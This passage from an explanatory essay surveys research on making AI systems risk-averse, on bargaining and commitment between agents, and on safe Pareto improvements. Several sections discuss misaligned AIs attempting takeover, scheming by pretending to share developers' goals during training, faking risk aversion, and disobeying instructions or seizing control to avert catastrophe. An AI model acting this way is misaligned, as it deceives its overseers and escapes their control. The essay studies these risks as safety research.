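But an opponent that knows an agent is risk-averse expects it to play Flexible, and so has more reason to play Hard. If they play this way, the agent gets 30.

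The Nash solution also gives the more risk-averse party less. Bob, who had square-root utility, got 33.3 of the 100 units under that rule, and would have got 50 if he had been risk-neutral like Alice.

For a CARA agent, the disadvantage grows with the size of the pot. The table shows how an agent with a = 0.01 per dollar does against a risk-neutral opponent as the total value of the 100 units changes.

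| Value of all 100 units | Agent plays Hard only if p is below | Agent's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.30 | $44 |
| $1,000 | 0.006 | $218 |
| $10,000 | almost 0 | $457 |

When the pot is a hundred times larger, the agent gets only about ten times as much. This matters little to the agent, since $457 already gives it 99% of its maximum possible utility, but it might matter a lot to anyone who relies on the agent's share.

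Two equally risk-averse agents would split the pot evenly under the Nash solution. Risk aversion reduces an agent's share only when its opponent is less risk-averse, so each developer has a reason to make its own system slightly less risk-averse than its rivals'.

### The case for training it

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes risk aversion as an extra line of defense in case an AI turns out to be misaligned. A misaligned AI might try to take over, and humans could bargain with it by offering to pay it not to. A risk-neutral AI that gave itself a 50% chance of success would want more than half the resources in the universe in return.

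A CARA AI would settle for much less. Suppose that a is 0.01 and that the AI thinks rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise, it will cooperate for a payment with a utility above 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. About $394 is enough, which is roughly 10 cents a day when spread out as a wage.

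A far less risk-averse AI would also be affordable. With the risk-aversion parameter *a* at 0.000001, an AI is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral about ordinary sums. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that it would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which may be less than its work is worth. Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

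An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) cares more about whether the other party will keep a promise than about how much it promises. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. For the same reason, no promised payment will persuade it to cooperate once it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill expect this to be true of extremely powerful AIs. They want to make deals with earlier AIs, which could reveal their misalignment or help with safety research.

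An AI that is cautious with its own money can still be a tough negotiator for its client. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge fund trader, whose employer designs bonuses that make a cautious person take risks with the fund's money. For example, a client could pay an AI $16 for winning 30 units, $29 for 50 and $43 for 70. If the AI's risk-aversion parameter a is 0.01, its utility from these payments is about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, which is proportional to the units won. The AI would then be risk-neutral about the client's units, and its threshold for playing Hard would go back up to 0.4. Clients who want a tough negotiator could therefore undo much of the peaceful effect of risk aversion.

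### Why it might be easy to train

Developers can easily calculate which of two gambles a CARA agent should prefer, even without knowing how much money the AI thinks it has, because CARA choices don't depend on wealth. By contrast, they may struggle to tell whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code really followed its instructions.

Thornley and MacAskill also think an AI could learn risk aversion before it can scheme, which means pretending to share its developers' goals during training so it can pursue its own later. To scheme, an AI has to understand its situation and have long-term goals. It may also need both of these to follow complicated instructions well, but it can prefer safer gambles without either. In an experiment they cite, a single pass over 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse.

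That result shows that a model can learn the trait quickly, but not that a model would learn it before becoming able to scheme. GPT-4o had already learned a great deal about the world when it saw those examples. Developers would have to start risk training early, because an AI that was already scheming could pretend to be risk-averse.

It is also unclear whether training an AI to be risk-averse would change what it wants. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, is risk-neutral about them and knows that every extra dollar buys one more. If it is rational, it must also be risk-neutral about dollars. To make it risk-averse about dollars, training has to change what it wants, give it false beliefs about money or make it irrational. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what it wants, since false beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance on other tasks.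 But the AI might learn to be irrational only about the kind of gamble it saw in training, which would do little harm elsewhere.

### How far the training carries over

Developers can afford to train an AI on gambles for small sums, but the AI's most important choice may be whether to attempt a takeover. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes would carry over to high stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes, such as a sum described as able to buy vastly more than $10 billion buys today.

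Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of the cases with astronomical stakes. Fine-tuning on worked answers that applied constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%. The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and four other models showed similar effects.

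Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Even the best-trained versions gambled in about three cases out of ten, and a misaligned AI might have more than one opportunity to rebel. The model also had nothing to gain or lose from its answers, and an AI might treat a real opportunity to take over very differently from a question about one.

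Dhoot and colleagues tried training a general character instead. They wrote twelve versions of a constitution, a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid," and trained four models to behave as though this text were always in their prompts. Each model answered questions about uncertain decisions, such as how to manage savings or award grants. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt computed how likely it would have been to write the same words, and training made the model more like the copy. None of the training questions used the benchmark's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

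All four models readily followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models behaved almost as cautiously without it, while the two Qwen models had improved much less. Model family mattered more than model size. The Gemma models changed little over roughly the first two million training tokens and then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped training early might have concluded that the method didn't work.

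The results differed when the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" or by having the model act through a software tool. With the best constitution, the two Qwen models made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases across four kinds of test, compared with 46% to 57% when trained on the benchmark's own questions. For the Gemma models, training on those questions worked at least as well as the constitution. The Qwen figures somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of twelve constitutions.

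When they weren't given a menu of options, the models trained on benchmark questions often answered in the style of their training examples and put the entire budget on the gamble. This seems more like a habit tied to the format than a change in their risk preferences. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious in every case where a CARA agent would only just have accepted the gamble. An AI that bargained this cautiously would concede more than its developers intended.

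In both studies, some of the caution carried over to gambles with a user's money. This could be a drawback for an AI that bargains for someone else, since it might accept a smaller share when its client would have risked a fight for a larger one.

### What attitudes current models have

Models can become risk-averse without anyone intending it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the caution persisted when prompts encouraged risk-taking.

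Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied almost fourfold. Their estimates suggest, for example, that Qwen 3 8B would favor an investment that returns 9% on average with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 30%, while Ministral 3 8B would favor one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. Two companies that delegated the same decision to different models could therefore take quite different risks without having chosen to.

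The models answered with a single letter and could not reason first. Models that do reason seem to behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between simple gambles. The leading reasoning models chose much like an agent that maximizes its average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation for the leading conversational models was below 0.5.

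Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of this difference. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, and the mathematical version like the reasoning models. So two common kinds of training may have opposite effects, with safety training making models more cautious and mathematical training bringing them closer to risk neutrality. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, though, so it provides little evidence about how reasoning models behave when the stakes are very high.

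A reasoning model might also be risk-neutral because it treats the choice as a math problem whose correct answer is the option with the highest average payoff. Rational choice theory doesn't require risk neutrality, so a CARA agent that prefers $39 to the coin flip hasn't made a calculation error.

### A taste for safety or a mistake about probability

A cautious choice can also come from a mistake. Suppose two agents both have good evidence that p is 0.3 in the Hard/Flexible game, and both play Flexible. One has square-root utility, so its threshold is 0.19. The other is risk-neutral, but it exaggerates the danger and acts as though p were 0.45. If someone points out the exaggeration, the second agent will switch to Hard. The first will keep playing Flexible, because its choice doesn't rest on a mistake. So reflection could make one of these equally peaceful agents more aggressive.

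Current models make some mistakes of this kind. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often changed their choices when the same gambles appeared in a different order, or when the prompt described outcomes as losses instead of gains. The models also chose differently when they saw past outcomes instead of probabilities. That last difference may be partly reasonable, since 20 past outcomes give only an estimate of a probability, but the order of the gambles should make no difference.

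Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments consistently and always preferred one that had both a higher return and less risk. But when a model was choosing between two investments, adding a third that was worse than both changed how strongly it preferred one over the other. In bargaining, an opponent might exploit this by adding an offer that nobody would accept, to make another offer look better.

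One way to separate a model's attitude to risk from its errors in judging danger is to ask it how dangerous a situation is before asking what it would do. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and 100 people in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Participants flew a simulated drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and invested money. They rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100, so the researchers could compare how boldly participants acted at the same level of perceived danger.

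Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes fell in a much narrower range than people's. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's differences, though they did not test this.

The consistency is some evidence that most of these models have a general attitude to risk. But the near-perfect agreement between tasks depends on leaving out Grok 4, and none of the tasks involved another agent that might respond to a model's caution. A model that is careful with patients may still make risky demands when bargaining, especially if it underestimates how often other agents will refuse.

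### Whether a CARA agent would want to change

Thornley and MacAskill admit that CARA preferences seem unwise to them. They still argue that a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon them, because these preferences are consistent. Nobody can get a CARA agent to accept, one by one, a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

A second part of their argument concerns repeated gambles. Many risk-averse agents that refuse a favorable gamble once would accept a long enough series of them, because the wins and losses tend to even out. Since life offers many gambles, such an agent might conclude that it should act risk-neutral. A CARA agent doesn't have this reason to change its behavior. It would refuse to pay $40 for the coin flip for $100, because the flip is worth only $38 to it. It would also refuse to pay $4,000 for 100 separate flips, because it values them at about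 $3,800.

This is consistent, but it shows how strange CARA preferences can be. The 100 flips have an average profit of $1,000 and less than a 2% chance of losing any money. A person who turned them down might see those odds as a reason to reconsider. For the CARA agent, the rare losses are bad enough to outweigh the likely gains.

The argument also applies to copies of an AI. If many copies of a risk-averse AI each face a separate gamble, they might all prefer that every copy accept, and an AI that treats its choice as evidence of what its copies choose might then accept too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that this problem doesn't arise for a true CARA agent. Dhoot and colleagues still worry that an agent reasoning this way may drift toward risk neutrality. Both could be right, because trained models only approximate CARA.

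Thornley and MacAskill accept that an approximate CARA agent may be exploitable. They argue that it would have no reason to change its preferences, because the problem comes from limited computing power, which new preferences wouldn't fix. This is plausible for an agent that tries to follow CARA and sometimes miscalculates. It is less convincing for a model whose choices depend on the order of the options, because such a model may not have a settled risk attitude to preserve. When the model notices this, it could resolve the inconsistency by becoming either a CARA agent or risk-neutral.

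Consistency isn't a reason to keep one risk attitude over another, since a risk-neutral agent is consistent and so is an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whatever its risk-aversion coefficient a. A stronger reason to expect stability is that a CARA agent considering becoming risk-neutral would expect its future self to take gambles it now thinks are terrible.

Even so, an agent's attitude to money can change while its deeper preferences stay the same. Suppose an AI wants money only to make paperclips. If the price of paperclips doubles, each dollar buys half as many, so the AI should halve its a from 0.01 to 0.005. The payment that keeps it from rebelling then rises from $394 to almost $790. Larger changes in what money can buy, such as those caused by a new technology, could have a much larger effect.

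### Objections about losses and power

Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) are extremely averse to large losses. With a risk-aversion coefficient a of 0.01, an agent would pay up to $1,539 to remove a 1% chance of losing $2,000, although the average loss is only $20. Anyone who could credibly threaten the agent with that 1% chance could therefore demand most of the $2,000. The agent's overseers would probably object to such a payment, though the agent itself might not.

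Thornley and MacAskill also consider the danger that an AI with CARA preferences about the state of the world might attempt a takeover to prevent a catastrophe, or disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of one. They reply that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and that it could use its pay to soften one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover would prevent. With the earlier probabilities, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of a catastrophe that nothing softens. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive its pay 51% of the time, which lowers that chance to 9.8%, so it cooperates.

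Whether this reply works depends on the probabilities involved. If an instruction would make a very unlikely catastrophe a thousand times more likely, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could soften the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill consider this problem only partly solved, and they advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare without other constraints.

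Critics in online discussions of the proposal have also objected that humans are themselves a source of risk, so a powerful enough AI might see taking over as the safe choice, even if its preferences hadn't changed. An AI whose pay is worth $800 already has a utility of 0.9997, so if it is sure of being paid, it would attempt a takeover only with more than a 99.97% chance of success. An extremely capable AI might have that high a chance. Another objection is that a very cautious misaligned AI might refuse deals too, because accepting one would reveal that it is misaligned.

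### How likely a risk attitude is to become fixed

Training an agent to earn a high average payoff pushes it toward risk neutrality, so developers who want a risk-averse agent have to reward caution. If 30% of training opponents play Hard, for example, playing Hard still earns more on average, so training favors a risk-neutral agent over a more cautious one with square-root utility. If fewer than 19% or more than 40% of opponents play Hard, the two agents make the same choice, so training doesn't favor either.

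An agent can use ordinary evidence to correct its estimate of how often gambles fail and to learn what resources will buy, but that evidence can't show that it is wrong to prefer a certain $39 to a coin flip for a larger sum. A cautious agent may also get less evidence about what bold demands would bring, because it rarely makes them.

An agent has reason to keep coherent preferences with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), but not a habit of exaggerating small probabilities or favoring whichever option comes first, since either habit makes it worse at getting what it wants.

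Probability theory provides an independent standard for finding mistakes in reasoning about probabilities, but it doesn't determine how risk-averse an agent should be. When an AI bargains for someone else, the client's own attitude to risk is a reasonable standard, but the AI may not know it. A coherent aversion to risk could therefore become fixed early if developers successfully train for it. Many current models' attitudes to risk still depend on the wording of the question, so further training or reflection could easily change them.

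## How fixing one feature constrains the others

A developer who trains one feature may end up fixing a different one, because several features can produce the same behavior. Suppose a developer wants copies of a system to share resources peacefully, and rewards the system for playing Flexible in the Hard/Flexible game against a copy of itself, with all 100 units worth $100. Three very different agents would earn the full reward:

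- A pessimistic agent puts p at 0.5. It is risk-neutral and ignores the fact that it is facing a copy.
- A cautious agent puts p at 0.35 and also ignores the copy. It has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a = 0.01, which lowers its threshold to 0.30.
- An evidential agent puts p at 0.2 and is risk-neutral. It follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and thinks there is a 20% chance that the copy is bound to match its choice.

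The developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| | Long record shows the copy playing Hard 35% of the time | Pot shrinks to $10 | Unrelated system replaces the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pessimistic agent** | Hard | Flexible | Flexible |
| **Cautious agent** | Flexible | Hard | Flexible |
| **Evidential agent** | Flexible | Flexible | Hard |

The record lowers the pessimistic agent's estimate to below 0.4. The smaller pot raises the cautious agent's threshold to 0.39, which is above its estimate. Without a copy to match it, the evidential agent faces an ordinary gamble with p = 0.2.

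An agent that considers an equal split fair would play Flexible in all three tests, and so would an agent that is both pessimistic and evidential. The developer therefore also has to make the changes in combination. It is hard to change only one thing. Many of the models Kim tested expected people to play differently from AIs, so a new opponent may change a model's forecast as well as its view of how similar the opponent is to itself. Telling the model the odds of a Hard move would reduce this problem.

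The larger Gemma model that Dhoot and colleagues trained to be risk-averse shows how misleading a single kind of test can be. When the alternative was a long shot, it chose as a CARA agent would in 86% to 97% of cases. But when the researchers asked what share of a budget it would put into a favorable gamble, its median answer was zero, while the right answer for a CARA agent was typically 13%, so it had learned to avoid gambles rather than weigh them. The original benchmark contained a warning of this, because the model's score on questions designed to catch excessive caution had fallen from 82% to about 62%.

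### Why an updateless agent keeps its old prior

Some features constrain each other logically as well as through training. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto describes updatelessness as a commitment to maximize expected value from the perspective of one's prior. An agent that fixes updatelessness early therefore tends to fix its prior too.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses a game of Chicken to show how this can go wrong. Alice faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will dare, and dares if it foresees that she will swerve. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she alone swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves.

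If Alice always dares, her expected loss is 10 times the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she swerves whenever it dares, she loses 1. Always daring is therefore better if she thinks that probability is below 10%.

Suppose Alice puts the chance that the predictor is crazy at 5% and adopts a policy of always daring, and the predictor then dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so Alice now knows that this one is crazy and that she will lose 10 by daring but only 1 by swerving. She dares anyway, because she still judges her policy by the original 5%. If 30% of predictors are actually crazy, she loses 3 on average by following this policy.

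Responding to Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent still uses its prior to decide which information should change its actions. For example, Alice could plan to swerve if a survey finds that crazy predictors are common. But if her prior is that normal predictors would probably fake such a survey, she will plan to ignore it, and will keep ignoring it even if it is genuine.

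Updateless agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash. Soto doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. As an AI improves at Go, it can beat humans more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks coordination is more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. Yudkowsky expects such agents to coordinate well, but neither has a proof.

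### What an open-minded version repairs

Alice's prior might also leave out a possibility. Suppose she has never considered that a predictor could be crazy until one dares. If she is "closed-minded," she ignores the new possibility and crashes. If she is "open-minded," she asks what probability she should have given it at the start and switches to the policy that would have been best then. If she decides she should have given crazy and normal predictors equal probability, she would have lost 5 on average by always daring, so she swerves.

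This differs from ordinary updating. If Alice decides that crazy predictors deserved a prior probability of only 5%, she still dares, regardless of what she has just seen. Open-mindedness lets her add a missing possibility, but Macé and colleagues don't say how she should choose its probability. They also set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and the discovery of better principles for choosing priors.

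A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice by daring. This makes her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy whenever others might exploit the revision, but she would then crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the kind that others can sometimes exploit. That seems right in this game, since Alice loses 1 when exploited and 10 in a crash.

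An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded because others can predict a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. Soto thinks the open-minded version helps identify which partial commitments seem safe, but doesn't remove the conflict between learning and strategic advantage.

An agent's attitude to risk affects how soon it takes on such commitments. In the earlier example of a commitment race, a risk-neutral agent commits to Hard unless it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that the other agent has already done so. With square-root utility, the threshold is 35%. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a = 0.01 and a pot of $1,000, it is about 5%. Making a system risk-averse could therefore give it more time to improve its prior and reconsider what is fair before it commits.

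### Side effects of training for caution

Training for one trait can change others that have no logical connection to it. Dhoot and colleagues gave their risk-averse models multiple-choice questions about other dispositions, including "myopic reward," a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. They also tested the models on Newcomb's problem and DTBench's questions about attitudes to decision theory. The table shows each model's score before training and its average score after training on the twelve risk-averse constitutions.

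| Model | Prefers myopic reward | One-boxes | Agrees with EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% → 68% | 48% → 60% | 63% → 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% → 43% | 78% → 82% | 63% → 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% → 72% | 88% → 91% | 74% → 65% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% → 26% | 94% → 96% | 70% → 69% |

The risk-averse constitutions substantially raised the preference for myopic reward in all four models. Two control constitutions help show whether caution was responsible. One, for a risk-neutral character, raised the preference by about one point in one model and lowered it in the others. The other, for an unrelated character who looks after a small town's mineral collection, barely changed it in the Gemma models, but in the Qwen models it raised the preference about half as much as the risk-averse constitutions did. So caution seems to be a large part of the cause, but training a Qwen model to adopt almost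 any new character may have some effect.

The changes in decision theory are harder to interpret. The models one-boxed more often, as EDT recommends, but agreed with EDT less. Agreement with causal decision theory (CDT) rose by 4 to 7 points in three models and hardly changed in the fourth. The mineral collector's constitution also increased one-boxing in all four models and reduced agreement with EDT in three, so much of the change may have little to do with risk.

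Dhoot and colleagues welcome a small shift toward CDT, because it could counter the drift toward risk neutrality that they worry about. But a shift toward CDT, like the one in the Kimi experiment, gives an agent less reason to split evenly with a copy.

Greater myopia could make an agent a weaker bargainer. Suppose an agent can accept 30 units in every round, or refuse once, get nothing in that round and receive 50 in every later one. If it values each round at d times the one before, refusing is worth more only when d is above 0.6. An agent that training has made both cautious and impatient might therefore give in when a patient one would hold out. This is only a possibility, because the researchers measured answers to questions, not behavior in repeated bargaining.

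### Avoiding the worst outcomes without agreeing on fairness

Agents can avoid disaster even if some features of their bargaining aren't settled. With a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), each agent does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they started with. Usually, the agents make a failure to agree less harmful but bargain as though it were still just as harmful. They can do this with surrogate goals, or by agreeing to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Armies did something similar when they let two champions fight in their place.

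In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B bargain over the values of a successor. Each submits a program to a central server. A's program always demands a 50% share. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. If these programs are run, the device goes off.

Each agent can instead put its original program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

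1. It checks whether the other agent has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it runs the original program.
2. If so, it still makes the original demand, which is 50% for A and 80% for B.
3. If the demands clash, it proposes a less destructive fallback. Here, both programs propose that each agent attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
4. If the proposals match, both agents carry out the fallback. Otherwise, the original programs determine what happens.

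The agents still end up in conflict, but they avoid the doomsday device without either one lowering its demand or accepting the other's idea of a fair share. They only have to agree that one kind of conflict is better than another. Alice and Bob, whose bargaining rules led them to claim 66.7 and 38.2 of 100 units, could likewise keep their rules and avoid a war.

### Why agents might not take part

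Making conflict less harmful can tempt agents to demand more. Suppose both agents in the Hard/Flexible game know that they will each get 30 units instead of nothing if they both play Hard. Hard then yields 70 against a Flexible opponent and 30 against a Hard one, while Flexible yields 50 and 30 against the same opponents. Hard is never worse, so both play it and get 30 each, even if they would otherwise have split evenly. The 30-unit fallback helps them only if they choose their demands as though it didn't exist.

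For this reason, an agent may take part only if doing so won't lead its counterpart to demand more. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence," an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under "foreknowledge independence," it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't, meets only the first condition. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

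Agents might also disagree about the fallback, which would give them a new bargaining problem. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Aliceland and Bobbesia are dividing territory worth 100, and a war would do an average of 50 in damage to each of them. One country might want to replace the war with a lottery based on each side's chance of winning, while the other might want a coin toss.

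To get around this, each nation's program lists a set of acceptable fallbacks, and the programs pick an efficient one from the overlap. Each nation adds outcomes to its list that leave the other no better off than if it had conceded the whole territory, so the additions don't reward the other for holding out. If both nations do this, their lists overlap, and neither can get less than zero, its payoff from conceding everything. Zero may still be far worse than a good deal, but this rules out the war, in which each would lose 50.

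The proof doesn't assume a shared idea of fairness, but it depends on other features. The agents must know each other's payoffs, be able to verify each other's programs and commit independently. Each must also expect that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback, and neither can treat its own choice of program as evidence about the other's. A CDT agent meets this last condition automatically, but an EDT agent bargaining with a copy may not. DiGiovanni lists as an open question how AIs' attitudes to decision theory affect their incentives to use SPIs.

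### How early choices could rule out these improvements

DiGiovanni expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident, because AIs or their developers could accidentally remove the ability or the incentive to use them. The ban on value changes described earlier, for example, might remove the ability.

The order in which an AI makes commitments could remove its incentive to keep its demands moderate. If it adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it already cares about whatever others will threaten, so it has reason to limit its demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target a goal it doesn't yet care about, it can demand more at little risk to itself. Its counterparts may foresee this and refuse to redirect their threats to that goal. Building software that separates an AI's basic demands from the renegotiation program around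 them could keep options open, and DiGiovanni mentions this as an ability AIs might develop.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or reject SPIs because of clear reasoning mistakes. It also hopes to produce a checklist of choices that could rule SPIs out, and to persuade AI companies to take low-effort precautions, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data. DiGiovanni acknowledges that results from current models may not apply to future ones, and that trying to prevent these mistakes could have harmful side effects.

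### Deals that depend on uncertainty

Keeping options open also has a downside, because some deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, you can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically.

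In its main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country has logarithmic utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and a deal that guaranteed each 5,000 would be far better for both.

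As one side becomes more likely to win, it eventually stops accepting an even split. A country with a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at about 3,980 units and would still accept 5,000. At 95%, it values the gamble at about 6,310 and would reject 5,000. The two sides could still make a deal, but the weaker side would get at most about 3,690 units. If both sides wait until the winner is certain, the loser has nothing left to offer.

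This argument depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral country would value the original gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down the even split. So developers who fix their systems' risk attitudes early also help determine which deals those systems will accept.

Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal. People who are less risk-averse could insure others against changes in how much wealth there is to share. People could also make deals that depend on the answer to a moral question, such as whether objective moral facts exist, and a trusted AI would judge the answer. Someone who would care more about doing good if such facts existed could then have more resources in that case and fewer otherwise.

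A deal between great powers would be hard to enforce, because a country that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break it. An updateless country would keep its word, since sharing looked best when it didn't know who would win. The disposition that makes Alice crash into a crazy predictor would make this deal easier to keep. Countries that aren't updateless could try to grow at the same pace and punish small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive and both are patient. It would be harder if the AI systems advising them were more myopic.

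Forethought considers resource-sharing deals between major powers the most promising kind of early agreement, but also the hardest to achieve, and warns that rash ones could do great harm. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of its argument, proposes requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and allowing them to void deals that were clearly misguided when they made them. This right would have to be narrow, because whoever came out ahead would have a strong incentive to argue that the deal was misguided from the start.
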